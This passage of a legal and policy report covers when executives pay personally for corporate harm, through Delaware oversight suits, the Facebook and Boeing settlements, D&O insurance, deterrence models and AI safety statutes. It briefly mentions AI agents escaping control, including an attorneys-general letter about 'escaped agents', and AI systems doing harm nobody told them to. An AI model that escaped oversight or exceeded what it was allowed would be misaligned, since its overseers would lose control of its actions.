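Fairhurst still won. Before suing on a company's behalf, shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the claim, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not consider it impartially. The McDonald's shareholders argued that asking would be futile because the directors faced liability over the same events. Five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, which removed that argument, so he dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too (Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, 2023).

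### Why carelessness is not enough

Delaware courts require bad faith because they treat a failure of oversight as disloyalty to the company. The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald's Directors Dismissed* (2023) quotes Laster as saying that directors and officers "cannot act loyally" if they consciously ignore evidence that the company is being harmed. Someone who tries to prevent a violation and fails has not been disloyal. Judges also know that most disasters look preventable afterwards, and that few people would join a board if one careless mistake could cost them billions.

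British bank regulators have less to prove than plaintiffs who bring oversight claims in Delaware. The regulators were able to fine Carlos Abarca of TSB for carelessness, but a Delaware oversight claim on the same facts would almost certainly fail.

Executives owe this duty to the company, not to the people it harms, so the families of Blue Bell's victims could not sue under it. Damages depend on what the company lost through fines, settlements and missed sales. If a company injures people without losing much money, its shareholders have little to recover. The customer burned by the app-controlled heater would have to sue on another ground.

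Software that acts on its own may create new duties of oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without permission, and cites *Caremark* and *Marchand* alongside Australian law. But in Delaware, directors are not liable merely because they ought to have known. A written warning would matter more. If OpenAI's leaders ignored the letter that 15 attorneys general sent Sam Altman about escaped agents, and another escape cost the company money, the letter would be strong evidence of a red flag.

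### The Facebook derivative suit

The case against Facebook's leaders was the first oversight claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). It followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2019, Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion over allegations that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

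The shareholders, led by two pension funds and a union's general fund, sued Mark Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and nine others. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) sets out their accusations:

- The defendants had failed to make sure that Facebook obeyed the 2012 order.
- Zuckerberg, Sandberg and five other directors had wrongly approved the $5 billion payment.
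- Zuckerberg had sold shares using information that the public did not have.

All of the defendants denied wrongdoing.

The shareholders' second and most unusual accusation was that Facebook had overpaid so that the FTC would not pursue Zuckerberg personally. If so, the directors had spent the company's money to protect its controlling shareholder. In the shareholders' favour, the FTC's majority had said the settlement secured more than the agency was likely to win in court. But a company can have good reasons to pay extra, such as ending an investigation years sooner.

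The shareholders had built their case over seven years. Before filing their main complaint, they went to trial under a Delaware law that lets investors inspect a company's records, and won access to 4,675 documents. They later obtained 1.7 million more and questioned over two dozen witnesses under oath. In January 2025 the court penalised Sandberg for deleting emails from a personal account.

After four days of failed mediation, the trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was due to last eight days. On the second morning of the trial, the two sides accepted a mediator's proposal, so Zuckerberg did not testify and the judge did not rule on whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

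The parties kept the settlement amount, $190 million, secret until November, when they filed the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025) with the Delaware Court of Chancery. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, according to Insurance Journal, or $8 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025). By either figure, the settlement was less than 3% of the claim. The court approved it on 7 April 2026.

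The agreement says the defendants "shall cause the Insurers" to pay, and it does not require Zuckerberg or anyone else to contribute. The defendants also kept any right to have Meta cover their legal fees. The money goes to Meta rather than to Facebook's users, minus whatever the court awards the shareholders' lawyers, who planned to ask for up to 30%, or $57 million.

Meta also agreed that Zuckerberg will lose his authority to decide whether other directors have conflicts of interest, and that a board committee will receive a quarterly summary of privacy problems. These changes could help future directors notice red flags, but they are modest for a company whose founder still controls most of the votes.

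### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to sue them. The board did not regularly discuss aircraft safety and had no committee responsible for it. The shareholders alleged that after the first crash, directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem and did not ask whether the aircraft was safe.

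The case settled within months for $237.5 million, and again the directors' insurers paid. Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. The victims' families had to bring separate claims against the company.

The claim against Boeing's directors was in some ways simpler than the one against Facebook's. Aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and the board's own records showed that it had paid little attention to safety. Facebook already had a privacy programme, so its shareholders had to show that the directors knew it was failing. They also had the harder job of proving that a settlement with the government was too expensive.

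The California State Teachers' Retirement System, one of the funds that sued, called the Meta settlement the second-largest in a Delaware derivative case, Tom Hals reported for Reuters. That ranking appears wrong, because Boeing's settlement and one with Tesla's directors were both larger.

Many oversight suits produce no money. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement over faulty skincare machines in which the company only formalized existing management committees and named an ombudsperson for product quality. The judge described these changes as "minor enhancements" in exchange for weak claims, and cut the lawyers' fee (*In re The Beauty Health Company Consolidated Stockholder Litigation*, 2026).

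### How the cost moves away from the executive

Four arrangements protect the personal wealth of directors and executives. The first is exculpation, a clause in the company's charter that waives certain damages. Delaware has allowed this for directors since 1986 and for senior officers since 2022. The clause can cover carelessness but not disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. For officers it applies only when shareholders sue for their own losses, so a chief executive can still owe damages for gross negligence in a derivative suit. Exculpation does not block a claim for failing to oversee, because that claim requires bad faith.

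Indemnification is a company's payment of an executive's legal costs, settlements or judgments. Delaware allows it if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. But in a derivative suit, the company can normally cover only legal costs, because any damages go to the company and it would be paying itself.

Companies usually pay an executive's legal fees as they arise, which lawyers call advancement. The executive promises to repay the money if a court decides they were not entitled to it. Advancement can continue even when the company is the victim. JPMorgan Chase bought a start-up called Frank, whose founder, Charlie Javice, was later convicted of defrauding the bank. According to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, JPMorgan has been trying to pause more than $20 million in legal-fee payments to former Frank executives.

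The company also buys directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. One part of a typical policy, called Side A, pays on behalf of individuals when the company cannot or will not. Side A matters most in a derivative settlement, because the company is not allowed to pay the damages itself.

These policies exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal profit, but usually only after a court has made a final ruling against the insured person. A settlement without admission therefore keeps the insurance in place. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court held that public policy does not forbid insurance even for fraud, so coverage depends largely on the insurance contract's wording.

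The fraud exclusion gives both sides a reason to settle. Executives who go to trial risk losing their insurance cover, and shareholders who prove bad faith may free the insurer from having to pay them. The second risk mattered less in the Facebook case because Zuckerberg could have paid billions himself. The difficulty of proving bad faith probably did more to keep that settlement low.

### One $100 million settlement

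Suppose the heater company is a solvent Delaware corporation, and the fire and the recall have cost it several hundred million dollars. Its shareholders bring a derivative suit alleging that the chief executive read the engineer's warning and ignored it in bad faith. The chief executive settles for $100 million and admits nothing.

The charter's waiver does not cover the claim, because the claim alleges bad faith. The company has paid $10 million in legal fees but cannot pay the settlement. Its D&O insurance covers the full $100 million, and no court has made a finding that would trigger the fraud exclusion. The chief executive therefore pays nothing. The insurers pay the company, and the shareholders' lawyers take perhaps $25 million of that.

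The table shows how the result changes with the facts.

| What happens | Insurers pay | Company pays | Chief executive pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The derivative suit settles and the insurance is sufficient | $100 million | $10 million in legal fees | Nothing |
| The derivative suit settles but only $60 million of insurance is left | $60 million | $10 million in legal fees | $40 million |
| Investors sue directly over misleading statements, and $60 million of insurance is left | $60 million | $40 million and the legal fees | Nothing |
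| A court finally rules that the chief executive acted in bad faith and orders $100 million in damages | Probably nothing | Nothing, if it recovers the legal fees | $110 million |

The second result is rare. Shareholders often accept what the insurers can pay, because the legal fees from a trial would use up more of the policy. The last result is the one executives fear, but it happens only if shareholders refuse every offer and then prove bad faith.

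Shareholders bear some of the cost even when the insurers pay, because the company buys the insurance with their money and its premiums may rise after a large claim. The chief executive may lose time, reputation or even the job, but pays none of the settlement personally.

### What executives cannot pass on

Some penalties have to fall on the individual:

- Nobody else can serve a prison sentence or a period of probation.
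- A ban cannot be transferred. In January 2023 the SEC barred Stephen Easterbrook, the former chief executive of McDonald's, from running a public company for five years. It found that he had misled investors about why he was dismissed.
- British financial regulators forbid firms and insurers to pay their fines on individuals.
- The SEC's standard settlement terms forbid individuals to seek reimbursement for civil penalties. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed in 2022 to pay $1 million over statements about the 737 MAX.
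- An executive who gives back pay loses that money. Easterbrook returned cash and shares worth about $105 million to McDonald's after the company sued him for hiding relationships with employees.

A small penalty can therefore cost an executive more than a large settlement. Abarca had to pay his fine himself, but the Facebook settlement did not require any of the 11 defendants to pay personally.

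It is less certain whether a company can cover an executive's criminal fine. Delaware lets a company reimburse an executive who acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Someone convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine without knowing of the violation might qualify, although a plea agreement or another law could prevent reimbursement.

### How often directors have paid

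In the best-known study of personal payments, *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner looked for cases from 1980 to 2005 in which outside directors (those who were not also managers) had paid damages or legal fees themselves. Public records rarely show who funded a settlement, so they interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers and brokers.

"Outside Director Liability", a 2006 study, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid out of their own pockets, ten of them over failures of oversight. Investors filed more than 3,200 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. The largest payments over failures of oversight followed the accounting frauds at WorldCom, where 12 directors paid $24.75 million, and Enron, where ten paid $13 million. Both companies were bankrupt, and the investors leading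 the cases had insisted that directors pay personally.

Only one of the 13 cases involved payments after a trial. In that case, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the directors of Trans Union had sold the company without informing themselves properly. They settled for $23.5 million but had only $10 million of insurance. The buyer's owners covered the rest and asked each director to give about $135,000 to charity. Delaware allowed exculpation the following year.

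Black and colleagues concluded that outside directors of a solvent company with good insurance faced little financial risk unless they had been dishonest. Their count does not measure the risk to executives, who know more about the business and are easier to blame. In one of the 13 cases, for example, a former chief executive paid most of the $2 million that individuals contributed. The study may also have missed some confidential payments.

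The Boeing and Facebook settlements fit the older pattern because both companies were solvent and insurers paid. Directors are more likely to pay when they have gained personally. Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return cash and stock options worth about $735 million after a shareholder challenged how much they had paid themselves.

In a companion article, Black and colleagues argued that whenever courts have threatened to make outside directors pay, markets and politicians have restored their protection. The 1986 law is a clear example, and Delaware's legislature has since moved in the same direction.

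### Delaware's new law and the moves to other states

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas, and other companies, including Meta, left Delaware or considered leaving. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, but by then the state's legislature had changed the law.

The March 2025 changes make it easier for a company to defend deals with its directors or controlling shareholder. They do not abolish the oversight duty, but they limit which records shareholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and presentations. This will often make it harder to get the emails that might show what directors knew. Minutes can still help if they show that a board never discussed a serious risk, as at Blue Bell.

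Nevada and Texas offer executives more protection than Delaware. Nevada normally makes directors and officers liable for damages only if they broke a duty through intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Delaware's standard for oversight claims is already close to this, so the difference matters more for other claims, such as gross negligence by an officer.

Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the stock, alone or as a group, and Tesla has adopted that limit. At a $1 trillion company with that limit, shareholders would need $30 billion of stock to bring such a suit.

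## Whether personal penalties change conduct, and whether they are fair

Most supporters of personal liability hope that fear of it will make executives behave better, but it can do little if an insurer pays. In December 2025 Todd Blanche, the US deputy attorney general, called individual accountability the "strongest deterrent" to corporate misconduct, much stronger than a "massive fine" on a company years later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Economists have worked out when he would be right, but researchers have found it much harder to show that personal penalties work in practice.

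### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

The argument for personal penalties starts from the fact that shareholders pay a company's fines. If a company pays a $1 billion fine, a hired executive who owns a thousandth of the shares loses about $1 million, while a founder who owns a tenth loses about $100 million. The argument therefore applies better to hired managers than to founders.

The second premise is that executives keep what they gain by risking other people's safety or money. A bonus or promotion often comes soon after a launch, while the harm may take years to appear. Companies can reclaim pay, as Wells Fargo did from John Stumpf, but they usually do so only after a scandal becomes public.

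The third premise is that a company cannot punish its own employees severely enough. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) built an economic model of this problem in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. Dismissed employees can find other jobs, and a company that sues an employee can recover only the assets it can locate. The state can often collect more, because a person who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from friends and relatives.

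In one example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. A careless employee has a 4% chance of causing it, and a careful one 1%. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort but reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile for society.

The company's harshest penalty is to withhold the year's wage of about $32,300 after an accident. A careless employee still earns $31,030 on average, while a careful one earns $30,000 after subtracting the cost of the effort, so the employee does not take care. If the state can add a $100,000 fine, and the company raises the wage to compensate for that risk, a careless employee averages $28,000 and a careful one still earns $30,000, so the employee takes care.

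The company benefits too. It pays a higher wage, but its total cost per unit falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the employee's fine from the company's liability, since otherwise the company would pay for more than the harm it caused.

The model is about employees whom the company wants to control. A chief executive is harder to discipline because the directors responsible for doing so may owe their seats to that executive. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, acknowledge a similar problem in public companies, where managers bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability for it.

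### The case for relying on the company's own discipline

A well-designed penalty on the company could make many personal penalties unnecessary. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, and courts increase the amount to allow for undetected wrongdoing, it has a strong incentive to control its staff. According to Arlen and Kraakman, it may punish culpable employees more cheaply and accurately than the state could, introduce financial controls that make misconduct harder, and investigate and report offenders. The threat of liability also convinces employees that the company means to do these things.

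Polinsky and Shavell agree that company liability is enough if employees have sufficient assets for the company to take. In one of their examples, the harm is $1 million and the employee needs assets of about $939,000. Many senior executives have that much, but almost nobody could cover a harm of $1 billion. Discipline by the company is therefore more likely to be enough for modest losses than for the disasters that lead the public to demand prison sentences.

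Raising the company's penalty above the full harm would not solve this problem, because a company in the model that already pays for all the harm is doing everything it can to make its employees careful.

Penalties on companies can also deter them from looking for wrongdoing, because the evidence they find may increase their own liability. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties might discourage professional firms from monitoring their staff. To address this problem, Arlen and Kraakman would reduce the penalty for companies that monitor and report misconduct, but still make them pay a substantial amount.

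Some writers would put even more weight on the company. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, point out that the law also influences people by expressing society's condemnation, and consider corporate liability vital for this. *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, a law review article, proposes that US states prosecute companies and then make them do business in the state through a public benefit corporation, on terms the state sets.

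The more persuasive position is that personal and corporate liability depend on each other. Coffee (2022) argues that executives can be deterred but that the most senior are hard to identify and prosecute. Corporate liability helps because it gives the company a reason to turn them in.

### How large would a fine have to be?

Suppose the heater company's chief executive will gain $2 million in bonuses and shares by launching before the safety tests are finished. There is a 5% chance that a court or regulator will penalise the chief executive personally. If only money matters, the launch will go ahead unless the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain:

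0.05 × fine > $2 million, so the fine must exceed $40 million.

Merely taking back the $2 million would not come close, since the chief executive would keep it 19 times out of 20.

The chief executive has $15 million, so a court cannot collect $40 million. But it could add a ban or a prison term. Assume that the chief executive earns $4 million a year, could earn $1 million in another line of work, and plans to work for ten more years. A permanent ban would then cost $30 million in lost pay. Assume also that the chief executive dreads a particular prison term as much as losing $30 million.

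| Penalty | Loss if punished | Expected loss at 5% | Greater than the $2 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine of $15 million | $15 million | $750,000 | No |
| The same fine, but the company pays it | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| The fine and a ban | $45 million | $2.25 million | Yes |
| The fine and a ban one year before retirement | $18 million | $900,000 | No |
| The fine and the prison term | $45 million | $2.25 million | Yes |

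A ban is a strong deterrent for an executive in mid-career but a much weaker one for an executive about to retire. Prison does not have this weakness, but it is expensive for society, and Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat it as a second-best choice when a person's limited assets or a legal cap makes fines too small.

Catching more offenders would also help. If the chance of punishment rose from 5% to 10%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that people respond more to a likely, modest penalty than to an unlikely, severe one, even when the expected loss is the same, which is a reason to hire investigators before lengthening sentences.

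The effect of personal penalties on conduct also depends on the standard of fault. Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for the company but penalties for employees only if they were negligent. A chief executive who can avoid all personal liability by finishing the tests has a strong reason to finish them. If the standard is clear and courts apply it accurately, the threat of prison can deter executives without the state imprisoning many of them.

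These calculations all assume that the chief executive knows about the danger and weighs the consequences. Someone who believes the heater is safe expects no penalty, and making the penalty larger will not change that.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

American prosecutors often settle with a company by agreeing to postpone or drop criminal charges in return for money, cooperation and reforms. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, collected 306 such agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had also charged at least one person who worked for the company in 104 cases, or 34%.

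Prosecutors charged 414 people in those 104 cases. The defendants included 26 chief executives, 28 finance chiefs, 13 presidents and 59 vice-presidents, but most were middle managers. The results were poor by the usual standards of federal prosecutions:

- 266 people pleaded guilty and 42 were convicted at trial.
- Only 128 of those 308 people received any time in prison, for an average of 40 months.
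- About 15% of the cases failed because of a dismissal, an acquittal or a successful appeal.
- Courts fined 144 people an average of $382,000.

These figures do not show how likely a guilty executive is to be punished. Garrett counted only companies that settled with prosecutors. He left out those that pleaded guilty or went to trial, and nobody knows how many others were never caught. But if prosecutors charged nobody at two-thirds of the companies that settled, the 5% chance in the heater example may well be too high for a chief executive.

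In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) studied 60 recent criminal cases over mortgage securities and the rigging of interest rates and currency markets. Only 13 ended in a prison sentence. He also counted just one prison sentence in more than a dozen cases connected with BP, Volkswagen, General Motors and Boeing. That count looks too low, because two Volkswagen employees, James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, went to prison in the United States.

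Buell's explanation is that fraud is harder to prove inside a legitimate business than in a simple swindle, and that jurors often see junior defendants as scapegoats for their bosses. He thinks better regulation would prevent more crime than prosecuting individuals does, though he does not oppose such prosecutions. He says nobody can estimate how much fraud they deter, because researchers cannot observe how many frauds people commit. A fall in convictions could mean that executives are behaving better or that prosecutors are missing more crimes.

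### Studies of certification and liability laws

Changes in the law offer a better test, because researchers can compare companies' behaviour before and after a change. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

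The SEC provided an early test in June 2002, when it ordered the heads of the largest American companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no unusual movement in share prices when executives certified the accounts or failed to. Hirtle (2006), however, found that the shares of large bank holding companies whose leaders certified rose. Both studies measured what investors learned from the certificates, so neither could show whether executives became more honest.

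Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied conduct more directly by examining how companies manipulated their reported profits. After the Act, companies did this less through accounting estimates and more through changes to the business itself, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives may have switched to a method that does not require signing false accounts. The Act also introduced stricter audits and new rules for boards, so the study cannot isolate the effect of certification.

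Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made executives and directors harder to sue by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before bringing any derivative suit. Because the states acted at different times, Lin, Liu and Manso could compare companies covered by a new law with companies not yet covered. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), they found that the protected companies spent more on research and produced more patents in fields that were new to them. The threat of lawsuits had apparently made managers more cautious about new ideas.

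Evidence from Nevada suggests that protecting managers from liability leads to worse accounting. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and those with weak controls may prefer Nevada's lenient law, so the law may have attracted companies with bad accounting rather than made their accounting worse.

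None of this research measured injuries, data breaches or other harm to customers. The studies of liability laws also concern shareholders' suits, in which insurers usually pay, so they reveal little about the effect of prison or a ban. The evidence suggests that managers respond to personal legal risk, sometimes by avoiding useful projects or finding another way to do the same thing. It does not show that punishing more technology executives would make their products safer.

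### US Justice Department policy since 2015

The US Justice Department has officially made individuals a priority for more than a decade. Yates (2015), in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, a memo she wrote as deputy attorney general, gave government lawyers six instructions:

1. Give a company credit for cooperating only if it discloses all relevant facts about every individual involved, whatever their rank.
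2. Investigate individuals from the beginning.
3. Share information between criminal and civil lawyers.
4. Do not let a settlement with a company protect individuals, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy.
5. Have a clear plan for the individuals' cases before settling with the company, and record the reasons if nobody is charged.
6. Consider suing individuals even if they could not pay a large judgment.

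In 2018 the first Trump administration relaxed the first instruction, so that companies in criminal cases had to identify only people who were substantially involved. The Biden administration restored the wider requirement in 2021. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says companies that want full credit must still provide all relevant facts about the individuals involved.

The larger change under the second Trump administration is in how prosecutors treat companies. In December 2025 Blanche told prosecutors to seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they could identify at least one culpable individual. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice published its first corporate enforcement policy to cover all criminal cases except antitrust. Under the policy, prosecutors will normally not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem. The department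 says this lets it pursue guilty individuals quickly.

This is partly what Arlen and Kraakman recommended, because companies have more reason to report their employees if doing so reduces the company's own penalty. But they wanted cooperative companies to remain liable for the harm, plus an amount to account for the chance of escaping detection. A company that avoids charges under the new policy must normally give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims, which may cost it much less.

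So far, the promised focus on individuals has not produced a visible increase in cases. TRAC, a research group that obtains government records, counted 4,332 white-collar prosecutions in the 2024 financial year, less than half the 10,269 of 1994 (*Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention*, 2025). Wiggins and Palma's *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026) reported that the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 1986. Prosecutors brought 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026, according to The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026), a pace that would bring the annual total to about half that of 20 years earlier.

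These totals include identity thieves and people who cheat on their taxes, so they do not measure prosecutions of executives. The decline also began long before the present policy. The department's Fraud Section, which handles many large corporate cases, charged and convicted about as many people in 2025 as in 2024, according to *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review* (2026).

Some recent settlements nevertheless fit badly with the policy's stated aim. *Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the example of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In June 2026 the company and its American payment processor agreed to pay $600 million over sales of illegal drugs and pill presses on Alibaba's websites. They avoided prosecution, and the department announced no charges against any individual.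 Tysen Duva, a senior department official, told the Journal that the facts, the evidence and the law had decided such cases.

Political intervention may also affect who faces charges. In November 2026, CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported that observers saw a pattern of Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, intervening in pending criminal cases against companies.

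### Many hands and scapegoats

Even if personal penalties deter, they may punish the wrong people. Large companies divide decisions among so many employees that it can be hard to say who is to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. At the heater company, an engineer might know about the fault, a marketing manager might approve the word "safe", and the chief executive might choose the launch date. A criminal court cannot combine what the three knew to find that one of them had a guilty mind. Yates admitted in her memo that guilt is particularly hard to prove for senior executives, who may be far from the daily work in which the misconduct happened.

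One option is to assign responsibility to a named manager in advance, as British bank regulators do. Penalizing that manager is fair if they had enough time, money and authority to do the job, but not if the company gave them the title while other senior executives could all overrule them.

A second reply is to accept that sometimes only the company deserves punishment. Garrett takes this view of some offences and argues that prosecuting individuals cannot replace prosecuting companies. Blanche's instruction creates a difficulty, because if prosecutors pursue a company only when they can identify a guilty individual, a company that spreads responsibility widely enough could escape punishment along with its executives.

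Scapegoating is a related danger. Garrett warns that senior executives, who may control the company's negotiations with prosecutors, can stay out of trouble while the company supplies evidence against their subordinates. A policy that rewards companies for naming culprits could make this worse. Yates told government lawyers not to simply accept a company's account, and to use the cooperation of lower-level employees to build cases against their superiors.

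Prosecutors can build cases against senior executives using testimony from their subordinates, as when Insys's former chief executive testified against its founder, John Kapoor. But this depends on junior employees having dealt directly with the people at the top. Juries can protect scapegoats to some extent by acquitting them, but an acquittal does not bring the more senior culprit to court.

### Hindsight and excessive caution

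People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this by giving volunteers information about a city's flood risk. In one group, 24% thought the city should pay for a precaution. Another group was told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them considered the city negligent. Instructing people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

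An executive could therefore be punished for a decision that looked sensible at the time. Polinsky and Shavell accept that such mistakes weaken the case for personal penalties, because people may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. Companies that were harder to sue did extra research, which suggests that liability does discourage useful work. This harm is easy to overlook, since patients who would have benefited from a delayed medical app seldom know about it and usually cannot sue.

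The hindsight objection is weaker if the executive received a specific warning, as John Park did, or defied a regulator's written order. It is much stronger against a general duty to prevent harm from a new technology, where there is no agreement yet on what reasonable care involves.

### Silence inside companies and the choice of leaders

Personal liability might make employees less willing to write down bad news. The heater engineer's email would be the best evidence against the chief executive, who might respond by telling staff to raise problems only in person. Employees may also refuse to speak frankly to the company's lawyers if they know the company will pass everything they say to prosecutors. The size of this effect is hard to measure because researchers can't count warnings that were never written down.

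If prosecutors must prove that an executive knew about a problem, the executive is protected when employees don't report it. The executive is much less protected if the law requires a proper system for reporting problems. Protecting employees who use the system would also help.

The last objection is that cautious people will refuse senior jobs and leave them to people who worry less about risk. Some British financial firms have told the government that personal accountability puts off foreign candidates. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies solve this by paying more. A 1% chance of a $100,000 fine adds $1,000 to the employee's expected pay. But a reckless candidate who thinks the chance is zero will not ask for the extra money, so they may look cheaper to hire.

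A clear negligence standard has the opposite effect, because careful people can expect to meet it and have less to fear than reckless ones. The objection is therefore stronger against a rule that convicts executives without requiring proof of fault.

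## AI laws and the proposals to add personal penalties

California, New York and Illinois can fine an AI developer for misleading the public about a serious risk or breaking its own safety rules, and the European Union can fine it far more. None of their AI laws sets a penalty specifically for the executive who made the decision, though some writers and politicians want to add one. An AI system can do harmful things that nobody told it to do, which would give legislators a problem that did not arise when executives were held liable for rats in a warehouse.

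### Whom the current AI laws punish

The three state laws are very similar. They cover "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

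| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The large developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The large developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027, with audits from 2028) | The large developer | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The model's provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
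| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | The company that breaks the ban | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own plan. Causing a catastrophe is not in itself a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

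The maximum penalties fell as the bills moved forward. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

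California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A hired executive who owns a thousandth of the company's shares would bear $1,000 of that penalty. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $600 million, of which the executive would bear $600,000.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model. A person can be an individual, but a chief executive does not become the developer by running a company that trains a model. The Act also allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a large model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, or who files a false one. A state lawyer could argue that this covers an executive, though the same passage counts the days on which "the entity" fails to comply. If the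 argument succeeded, the executive would owe at most $365,000 a year.

The EU's AI Act likewise lets an individual count as a provider but does not make a provider's managers liable. Member states set many of the penalties and could add personal ones in their own law.

New York requires each large developer to name three people to receive official inquiries. These contacts are not liable if their company lies to the regulator, whereas the managers whom companies name to Ofcom in Britain can be prosecuted for it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes a little closer to a senior manager regime. It requires the yearly outside audit to assess whether the company has designated senior people to carry out its safety plan and given them enough power. If the audit finds that nobody is in charge, the company must publish that finding, with any permitted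 redactions. The lead auditor must sign the report, but the Act does not require an executive to do so.

### How an executive could still be liable

All three state laws leave other legal duties in place. A company that follows SB 53 can still face a claim for negligence or deceptive marketing, and so can an executive who took part. Florida and Texas are using these grounds against Sam Altman.

Lying in an official report could also be a crime under general law. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes an important false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. That statute does not automatically cover reports to a state office, but each of the three states can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. An executive who lied in a report to a federal agency could then be prosecuted under the statute. New York also makes it a crime to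 file a written document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the report was false, as they did with Joe Sullivan's statements about Uber, so an executive who signed an inaccurate report in good faith would have a defence. The state AI laws also excuse developers for misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added that exception to SB 53 while narrowing the bill.

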